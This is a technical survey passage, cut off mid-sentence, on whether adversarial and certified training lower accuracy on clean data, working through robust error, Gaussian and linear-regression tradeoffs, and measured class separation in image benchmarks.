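# Whether adversarial and certified training reduce accuracy on new data in high dimensions

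## What robust training minimises and how its errors are measured

Adversarial training and certified training both aim to stop small, deliberately chosen changes to an input from changing a machine learning model's prediction. Altered inputs that the model gets wrong are called adversarial examples, and the changes are often too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns and fits it to the altered inputs. Certified training fits the model using an upper bound on the error that any allowed change could cause, so that its robustness can be proved for many inputs.

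Both methods tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained some of the first image networks to withstand strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network classified 95.2% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8%. The problem is still open nearly a decade later. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, say the loss of accuracy limits the use of adversarial training in real applications, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that certified networks are generally far less accurate on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

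Several mechanisms could produce such a loss, and they call for different remedies. More data cures some of them and does nothing for others.

### Errors and budgets

A model with parameters θ takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as pixel values, and returns a score $f_\theta(x)$. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of the score is the predicted class. The model's standard error is the share of new, unperturbed examples that it misclassifies.

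Robustness has no meaning until someone states what the attacker may do. The perturbation set is the set of allowed changes, and usually it contains every change δ whose norm is at most some radius ε. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, so an ℓ2 budget limits the size of the change as a whole. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, so an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately and lets the attacker alter all of them at once. The robust error is the share of new examples for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong prediction:

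$$\mathrm{Err}(\theta;\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\text{there is a }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\text{ and }y\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\le 0\big].$$

At ε = 0 this is the standard error. In regression, where the target is a number, the standard risk is the expected squared error and the adversarial risk is the expected squared error after the worst allowed change.

The training budget ε_tr is the perturbation radius used in training, and the test budget ε_te is the radius the attacker is allowed in evaluation. Most experiments set them equal, but Kaulen and colleagues treat the ratio between the budgets as tunable, since certified training sometimes works better with a larger radius in training than in testing.

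### The min-max objective

Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each training example:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon_{tr}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation fits the model to the perturbed images that the attack finds. For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the perturbation set. It then repeatedly moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the set if it has left. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Training then updates θ with an ordinary gradient step, using the perturbed images in place of the originals.

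PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so an attack can only underestimate the robust error. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 PGD steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, but it does not extend to other kinds of attack.

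Certified training minimises an upper bound on the inner maximum. It computes limits on every output the network could produce under the allowed perturbations (a procedure called bound propagation) and evaluates the loss at the worst of those limits. The true worst-case loss can never exceed this value.

For one training example the three quantities stand in a fixed order,

$$L(\text{attacked input})\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\ \le\ L_{\text{certified}},$$

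and the one in the middle is out of reach for networks of useful size. As Kaulen and colleagues note, computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids a cost that can explode with the size of the network.

### Linear models: the attack in closed form

For a linear model, $f_\theta(x)=\theta^\top x$, nobody has to search for the attack. Call $y\,\theta^\top x$ the margin of an example. It is positive when the prediction is right, and its size measures how far the score is from changing sign. A perturbation δ changes the margin by $y\,\theta^\top\delta$. The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is by definition the largest value that $\theta^\top\delta$ can take when δ has norm at most 1. An attacker with budget ε can therefore lower the margin by ε times the dual norm and by no more:

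$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\theta^\top(x+\delta)=y\,\theta^\top x-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*.$$

A classification loss $g$ that falls as the margin grows is largest at this reduced margin, so the inner maximum disappears and adversarial training minimises the average of $g(y_i\theta^\top x_i-\varepsilon_{tr}\|\theta\|_*)$. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) builds its analysis on a version of this step that allows a larger budget in some directions than in others. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterpart for regression, where the worst squared error on an example is $(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$. The attacker pushes the prediction further from the target, on whichever side it already lies.

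The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

For weights θ = (3, 4), the input x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 has margin 3·1 + 4·0.5 = 5. Let ε = 0.5.

- Under ℓ2 the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the attack subtracts 2.5 and leaves a margin of 2.5. The attacker moves the input straight against the weights, by (−0.3, −0.4), to (0.7, 0.1).
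- Under ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the attack subtracts 3.5 and leaves 1.5. The attacker moves both coordinates by the full −0.5, to (0.5, 0).

At ε = 0.8, the ℓ2 attack still fails because it leaves a margin of 1, while the ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin to −0.6 and flips the prediction.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of two weights are close, but for d weights of equal size the ℓ1 norm is √d times the ℓ2 norm. That factor is about 55 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The ℓ1 norm determines how much an ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the margin, because the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε at once. A per-pixel change that looks negligible can therefore remove a large margin if the model spreads its weight over many pixels.

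### Splitting the robust error

The perturbation set includes the option of changing nothing, so an example that the model already misclassifies counts as a robust error too. The remaining robust errors are examples that the model gets right and that some allowed perturbation flips. Their share is the boundary error, since these are the correctly classified points that lie within reach of the decision boundary. No example belongs to both groups, which gives the identity that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, took as their starting point:

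$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that switching from standard to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%.

| CIFAR-10, published 2017–2019 | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
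|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

Adversarial training added 7.9 points of standard error and removed 50.2 points of boundary error. Here the exchange was plainly worth it for anyone who expected attacks. The identity does not promise that it always will be, and the robust error rises whenever the first change outweighs the second. (The last two columns come from a particular attack, so they are lower bounds.)

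Susceptibility is easy to confuse with boundary error. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, define it as the share of examples whose prediction an allowed perturbation can change, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 test examples right, and an attacker can flip the predictions for 15 of those 80 and 12 of the 20 it got wrong. The standard error is 20%, the boundary error 15%, the robust error 35% and the susceptibility 27%. Adding susceptibility to standard error gives 47%, which is higher than the robust error because it counts the 12 flippable mistakes twice. Robust error equals standard error plus boundary error, so it is at most standard error plus susceptibility.

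Susceptibility has the advantage of ignoring the labels and measuring only how steady the predictions are. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a susceptibility of zero and, with two equally common classes, a standard error of one half. Training that rewards steadiness can move a model partway towards such constant predictions.

### Perturbations that keep the label

To compute the robust error, we compare the prediction on x + δ with the label of x, which is fair only if that label still applies. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, call a perturbation consistent when the label has the same distribution given the perturbed input as given the original. Typical examples are rotating a photograph slightly and replacing a word with a synonym.

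Large perturbation budgets violate the condition. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey, which leaves neither a person nor a model any information to classify it by. They also note that ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5 on MNIST are large enough to confuse a person.

If all allowed perturbations are consistent, the rule that assigns the true labels has equal standard and robust errors, because an attack cannot change its output. Raghunathan and colleagues apply this to image benchmarks, arguing that people do not notice the perturbations, so a person is a predictor that is both accurate and robust. The argument holds for perturbation budgets that really are imperceptible, but it does not establish whether a given training method, with a given number of images, will find such a predictor.

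### How many examples for how many dimensions

The sample ratio n/d is the number of training examples divided by the input dimension. For linear models, it determines whether the data identify a unique set of weights, because fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations in d unknown weights. When n is smaller than d and the inputs are linearly independent, solutions exist for any targets and form a space of dimension d − n.

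Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a three-dimensional example in which the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Fitting it exactly determines the third weight but not the first two. The usual choice is the solution with the smallest norm (the minimum-norm interpolator), which sets both to zero. If their true values are not zero, the model errs on every new input where those coordinates affect the output. Adding perturbed copies of the training inputs adds equations, which changes the minimum-norm solution, but does not necessarily bring it closer to the true weights.

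Classification works the same way. When n is below d and the inputs are independent, some linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, and typically infinitely many do.

Theorists often let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, called the proportional regime. Random fluctuations vanish in that limit, and Tanner and colleagues, among others, derive exact formulas for the errors instead of bounds.

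The ratio n/d is a weaker guide for neural networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions, a ratio of about 16, yet the adversarially trained network in the table above classified every training image correctly, attacked or not, and failed on more than half of the attacked test images. A network's freedom to fit the training data comes from its parameters, which far outnumber its input dimensions.

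### Four comparisons

The statement that robustness costs accuracy can refer to at least four different comparisons, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

With unlimited data, one compares the most accurate predictor possible with the most robust one possible. This comparison does not depend on the training algorithm or sample size, so if the two predictors differ, more data will not remove the difference. They can differ only if perturbations change the correct answer, or if the class of models is too narrow to contain a predictor that is both accurate and robust. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem in which perturbations change the correct answer.

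With finite data, researchers train two models on the same n examples, one normally and one adversarially, and compare their standard errors. These can differ even when a single predictor minimises both standard and robust error. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave the higher standard error, but the gap narrowed as the subsets grew. This is hard to explain if the gap comes only from a conflict between the two goals. On MNIST, they found that adversarial training gave the lower standard error, most clearly with few examples.

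Clarysse and colleagues prove that adversarial training can raise the robust error of a linear classifier when n is smaller than d and the attack is directed, meaning that it uses its budget on the features that determine the class. Most people assume that adversarial training lowers the robust error, and it does in the CIFAR-10 figures above.

Certified training can also be compared with adversarial training instead of standard training. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that certified training had the higher standard error and the higher robust error on most of the image tasks they tried. Such comparisons can easily mislead, because an attack gives a lower bound on the robust error and a certificate gives an upper bound. A certified model with a proven error of at most 60% may be more or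 less robust than an adversarially trained one that fails on 50% of attacked images. De Bartolomeis and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same strong attack on both kinds of model. The two methods have since become less distinct, and one of the leading certified methods that Kaulen and colleagues tested minimises a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the certified bound.

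## When the most robust predictor is not the most accurate one

If a modeller knows the distribution of the data exactly, the most accurate rule is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class for each input. The rule with the lowest robust error is harder to find because an attacker can move an example to any point within the budget, and so the decision at one point affects the errors at all its neighbours. Where the two rules differ, more data cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

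### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

The best-known example of a conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with a small mean ηy and variance 1.

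With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations against the label. The sign of the average therefore predicts the label correctly about 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

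| Rule | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer rule cannot have both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when ε is at least 2η, any classifier with standard error s satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,s.$$

At p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature attains.

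The reason is that the attack makes two kinds of example look the same. When it shifts the weak features of a class +1 example by −2η, and the strong feature is correct, the result has the same distribution as an unperturbed class −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that answers +1 on such inputs is right about the attacked example and wrong about the unperturbed one. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the robust accuracy of any classifier is at most 19 times its standard error.

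These perturbations are not consistent in the sense defined earlier. A shift of 0.06 is small compared with the noise in any one weak feature, which has standard deviation 1, but 10,000 such shifts together produce an input that would normally belong to the other class. Whether robustness and accuracy conflict also depends on the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0.01, the average still has a mean of 0.02y under attack and is right 97.7% of the time, so it is more accurate than the strong feature both with and without the attack. The strong feature becomes the more robust of the two only when ε exceeds about 0.014.

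Adversarial training finds the robust rule here, and accuracy falls because that rule is less accurate on unperturbed data. Tsipras and colleagues also analyse a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a margin between the classes, under slightly stronger conditions (η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975). Minimising the ordinary expected loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% under attack. Minimising the adversarial loss gives accuracy p both with and without an attack, for any ε below 1.

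Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Standard training put weight even on pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also gave a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence that linear models of real images do combine weak features. But they note that a finite training set can also make noise look like a weak feature, so the result does not establish that the conflict between accuracy and robustness would remain with unlimited data.

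### Regression: every compromise in one formula

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) traces the full tradeoff between robustness and accuracy in linear regression with d independent standard normal features, a target $y=\theta_0^\top x+\text{noise}$, and an ℓ2 attacker.

As the previous section showed, the attack increases the absolute error |e| of a prediction to |e| + ε‖θ‖. Squaring this and averaging needs only the mean of |e|, which for a normal error is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. Javanmard and colleagues divide everything by d, so that the risks stay finite as the dimension grows. With σ² for the noise variance divided by d, the standard risk SR and the adversarial risk AR are

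$$SR(\theta)=\sigma^2+\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{d},$$

$$AR(\theta)=SR(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon_{te}\,\frac{\|\theta\|}{\sqrt d}\,\sqrt{SR(\theta)}+\varepsilon_{te}^2\,\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{d}.$$

The true weights θ₀ minimise the standard risk. The adversarial risk has two further terms, and both grow with the length of θ.

A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor lowers one risk without raising the other, and the Pareto curve consists of the pairs of risks that such predictors achieve. Only the length of θ and its distance from θ₀ enter the formulas. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one closest to θ₀ points in the same direction, so every Pareto-optimal predictor has the form aθ₀ with a between 0 and 1. Writing V² for ‖θ₀‖²/d, the curve is

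$$SR=\sigma^2+(1-a)^2V^2,\qquad AR=SR+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon_{te}\,aV\sqrt{SR}+\varepsilon_{te}^2a^2V^2,$$

as a runs from 1 down to the value that minimises AR.

With noise and signal both equal to 1 (σ = V = 1) and ε_te = 0.5, the risks are:

| Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 θ₀ | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 θ₀ | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

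Halving the true weights raises the standard risk by a quarter and lowers the adversarial risk by about 14%. Most of this reduction comes from shrinking the weights by the first quarter, which lowers the adversarial risk by 0.23 and raises the standard risk by 0.06. Shrinking them from three quarters to half their true size lowers the adversarial risk by another 0.06 but raises the standard risk by another 0.19. The adversarial risk is lowest near a = 0.52, and shrinking the weights further raises both risks.

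In this example, a vector of 10,000 standard normal features has length close to 100, and the attacker moves it by only 0.5. This still changes the true model's prediction by half of that prediction's standard deviation, because the attacker puts the whole change along θ₀, while the input's length is spread over 10,000 directions.

The conflict also depends on noise in the target. If σ = 0, the same formulas show that θ₀ minimises both risks whenever ε_te is below √(2/π). When the target is noisy, even θ₀ makes errors, and the attacker enlarges each error by an amount proportional to ‖θ‖. Slightly smaller weights reduce that damage immediately but raise standard risk only with the square of the shrinkage. Without noise, θ₀ makes no errors, so any shrinkage introduces errors, which the attacker then enlarges.

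Javanmard and colleagues show that adversarial training approaches the Pareto curve as the ratio of samples to dimensions grows. With few samples, the shrinkage it causes can lower the standard risk, as the next section discusses.

### Gaussian classes: imbalance and unequal noise

Shrinking a linear classifier's weights and threshold by the same factor doesn't change its predictions, which depend only on the sign of the score. The most robust linear classifier can therefore differ from the most accurate one only in its threshold or the direction of its weights.

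Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found a case where it lies entirely in the threshold. Their two classes are normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same unit variance in every direction, and a share π of the examples belongs to the positive class. Against an ℓ2 attacker with ε below ‖μ‖, the rule with the lowest robust error is

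$$\hat y(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big\{x^\top\mu\,\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)-\frac q2\Big\},\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

At ε = 0, the most robust classifier is the Bayes classifier. The attacker moves every example towards the other class by ε, so the attacked problem looks like an ordinary one whose class means are closer together. This makes x weaker evidence of the class, so the best rule relies more on which class is more common.

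The proof covers all classifiers, including deep networks. Among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary moves outwards by ε. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to show that for any classifier there is a linear one whose standard and robust errors are no higher.

With balanced classes q is zero, the threshold stays at zero for every ε, and one rule is best on both counts. With unbalanced classes the threshold moves. Dobriban and colleagues plot the case ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, for which the formulas give these errors:

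| Rule | Standard error | Robust error | Standard error in the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Most robust rule | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

The standard error rises by 2.5 points overall, entirely because of errors in the rare class. The most robust rule misclassifies nearly two thirds of the rare class, while errors in the common class fall from 4.5% to 0.9%. Always predicting the common class would give an error of 20% with or without an attack, so at this budget the Bayes classifier is less robust than a constant prediction.

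With three classes, the change can be more drastic. Dobriban and colleagues place the classes along a line, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. They show a case in which a rule that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. The most robust rule can also jump when the budget changes slightly.

Balance removes the conflict only because the attack is ℓ2 and the noise is the same in every direction. For two balanced classes with covariance matrix Σ, the margin formula of the previous section gives the robust error of a linear rule with weights w and threshold zero as

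$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_*-w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the ℓ∞ version, with a further term for unbalanced classes. When Σ is the identity, the ℓ∞ attack changes the best weights from μ to a soft-thresholded μ: each mean moves towards zero by ε, and features whose mean is smaller than ε get no weight at all. This is the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described, in a model where every feature is Gaussian.

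Unequal noise has a similar effect under ℓ2 attacks. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, assumes balanced classes and a general covariance matrix Σ. The Bayes classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, while the most robust rule has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack budget. If the features are uncorrelated with variances λᵢ, the weight of feature i changes from μᵢ/λᵢ to μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). A feature with a small mean but very little noise helps the Bayes classifier, but an attacker can easily override it.

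An example with two features shows how much standard accuracy the most robust rule can lose. The first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, the second has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01, and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier gives the second feature 30 times the weight of the first, and has a standard error of 0.08% and a robust error of 94%. The most robust rule has τ ≈ 0.68 and gives the second feature about 0.73 times the weight of the first. Its standard error is 11.2% and its robust error is 27.5%.

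Kumano's parameter r determines when this happens. It counts the distinct eigenvalues of Σ (the noise variances along its principal directions) whose eigenspaces contain a component of μ. If r = 1, all the directions that carry signal are equally noisy, so adding τ rescales the weights without changing their direction, and the two rules coincide. If r is 2 or more, the rules differ for every positive ε, and the robust rule has a strictly higher standard error because the Bayes direction is unique. The example has r = 2. Whether a conflict exists therefore depends on how the signal is spread over directions with more and less noise, and can't be determined from the number of dimensions alone.

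Kumano uses this result to study linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. Given labelled examples of a new task and one unlabelled input, such a model predicts the missing label without changing its parameters. All the tasks share the same μ and Σ but place them along different random axes. If the model has at least r layers, adversarial training over T tasks with N examples each brings its robust error to within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible value, including on new tasks. With standard training, robust error stays a fixed amount above that value when r is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, and Kumano proves that this loss persists with unlimited data.

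### How the loss shrinks with the budget

Most of the worked cases above use a budget ε comparable to the distance between the classes. Image benchmarks use much smaller budgets, so it matters how quickly the most robust rule approaches the Bayes classifier as ε falls.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how far the most robust rule can be from the Bayes rule, for two classes and classifiers of any shape. They use the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two rules assign to the same class, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth. The theorem also requires the difference between the two class densities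 to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

The two rates come from a trade-off between standard error and boundary error. For small ε, the boundary error is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by how many examples lie near it. The most robust rule therefore has some standard error but a shorter boundary.

- At a corner, cutting off the tip to a depth h shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h and so saves boundary error of order εh. The region cut off has an area of order h², and the class densities there differ by order h, so the standard error rises by order h³. The two balance when h is about √ε.
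- On a disc, reducing the radius by h also saves order εh, but the standard error rises by order h², and the balance lies at h of order ε.

Morris and colleagues give both calculations as heuristic evidence that the rates cannot be improved.

These are distances between regions, and the increase in standard error is even smaller. The two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so a small shift in the boundary adds little error. In the same calculations, the extra standard error is of order ε^1.5 for the corner and ε² for the disc. The unbalanced Gaussian classes of Dobriban and colleagues have a flat boundary and follow the smooth pattern, like the disc. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the robust threshold to within 0.08 of the Bayes threshold and lowers the extra standard error from 2.5 points to about 0.05.

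The theorem is less reassuring in high dimensions. It greatly improves on an earlier bound of order ε^{1/(d+2)}, which is about 0.999 for the 3,072 pixel values of CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 and so rules out nothing. The new exponents do not involve d, but the constant in front does. For smooth boundaries, that constant grows in proportion to d even with the other properties of the densities held fixed, so the bound is informative only when ε is small compared with 1/d. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, which needs roughly ε^(−2d) examples in the smooth case, or 10²⁰ for ten dimensions and ε = 0.1.

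Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on simple classes of models, and they describe the 2018 example of Tsipras and colleagues as a conflict among linear classifiers. But the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a more flexible model would not remove the conflict. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and let the budget shrink, whereas the budget in the 2018 example is twice the mean of the weak features.

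### Are image classes close enough to conflict?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that none of this applies to standard image benchmarks, because images of different classes lie too far apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their benchmarks included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of a large photograph collection).

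| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes (training images) | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

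If the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has no standard error and no robust error at radius r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction doesn't change. In every row of the table, half the measured distance between classes exceeds the usual perturbation budget.

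The separation that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes refutes one explanation for the accuracy that networks lose on these benchmarks, which is that images of different classes are too close together for any classifier to get the test set right both with and without an attack. It does not affect the proof of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in that proof overlap, as Yang and colleagues point out. They add that the attack budget in that example is too large for the separation between its class means, while typical budgets for images are well below the separation they measured.

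The measurements are weaker evidence about new images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Distances in a finite sample do not determine how close the underlying classes come, and in high dimensions almost any sample looks well separated. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features. Even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new examples. Images are not independent noise, and the example of human vision still makes a severe conflict less plausible for photographs, but the distances add little to that argument.

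Even the human example does not rule out some conflict between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on certain benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. A model that stops using those features may lose accuracy even if the classes don't overlap.

The nearest-member rule in the proof requires every image that could belong to each class, so it isn't a practical way to train a classifier. When only the training images are available, a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

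Yang and colleagues' own experiments in 2020 show the same gap between training images and new ones as the CIFAR-10 network in the previous section: their adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the attacked test images. On SVHN, they added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Test accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A network already on the Pareto curve could not have improved on both counts, so at least part of its earlier loss had another cause. (The attack took only ten PGD steps, so a stronger one might give lower figures.)

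Later experiments still show a loss of standard accuracy. Kumano trained six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the typical variation between the five runs, while accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Such losses could come from a conflict between accuracy and robustness, like the one Kumano proves for Gaussian classes, or from a shortage of training images. These experiments do not separate the two explanations.

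## Linear regression: robust training as shrinkage

Linear regression is the easiest setting in which to distinguish a conflict between accuracy and robustness from a shortage of data, because the attack's effect on the weights has a closed form. Adversarial training shrinks the weights, which can make the model more accurate on unperturbed data when examples are few, but makes it less accurate when they are plentiful and the attack budget stays fixed.

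### A penalty that grows with the errors

The residual of a training example is $r_i=y_i-\theta^\top x_i$, the gap between its target and the model's prediction. The attack enlarges every residual by ε times the dual norm of the weights, so adversarial training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

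The first term on the right is ordinary least squares, and the other two penalise large weights. Statisticians have long used similar penalties. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the squared error, and the lasso adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Adversarial training resembles ridge regression under ℓ2 attacks and the lasso under ℓ∞ attacks.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compares the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, predicting disease progression from ten measurements such as age and blood pressure. As the penalty increased, the weights under ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso followed very similar curves, and both methods set weights to zero. The ridge weights shrank gradually, whereas under ℓ2 adversarial training all ten weights dropped to zero at an ε of about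 0.3.

The collapse comes from the middle term of the loss, in which the average absolute residual multiplies the norm. Ridge regression and the lasso keep λ fixed, but here the penalty weakens as the fit improves. In 2023 Ribeiro and colleagues found a case where this dependence disappears. Suppose all targets are positive, every feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then the average absolute residual equals the average target for all such weights, and the ℓ∞ adversarial solution is also a lasso solution for some λ. The match is approximate for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, which explains the similar curves.

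### From an exact fit to zero weights

Take a single training example with x = (3, 4) and y = 10, and an ℓ2 attacker. The best weights point along x, because any other component would lengthen θ without changing the prediction. Write them as t·(0.6, 0.8), so that their length is t and the prediction is 5t. The loss is the square of

$$|10-5t|+\varepsilon t .$$

Increasing t by a small amount reduces the residual by five times that amount and increases the damage from the attack by ε times that amount. If ε is below 5, the sum of the residual and the damage falls until t = 2, where the weights (1.2, 1.6) fit the example exactly. If ε is above 5, the sum rises as soon as t leaves zero, so the best weights are zero. At ε = 5, every t from 0 to 2 is equally good. Ridge regression on the same example gives t = 50/(25 + λ), so for any positive λ the weights are nonzero but don't fit the example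 exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 paper gives both thresholds for any number of linearly independent training inputs. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y the list of targets, and let ‖·‖ be the norm that limits the attacker. The exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

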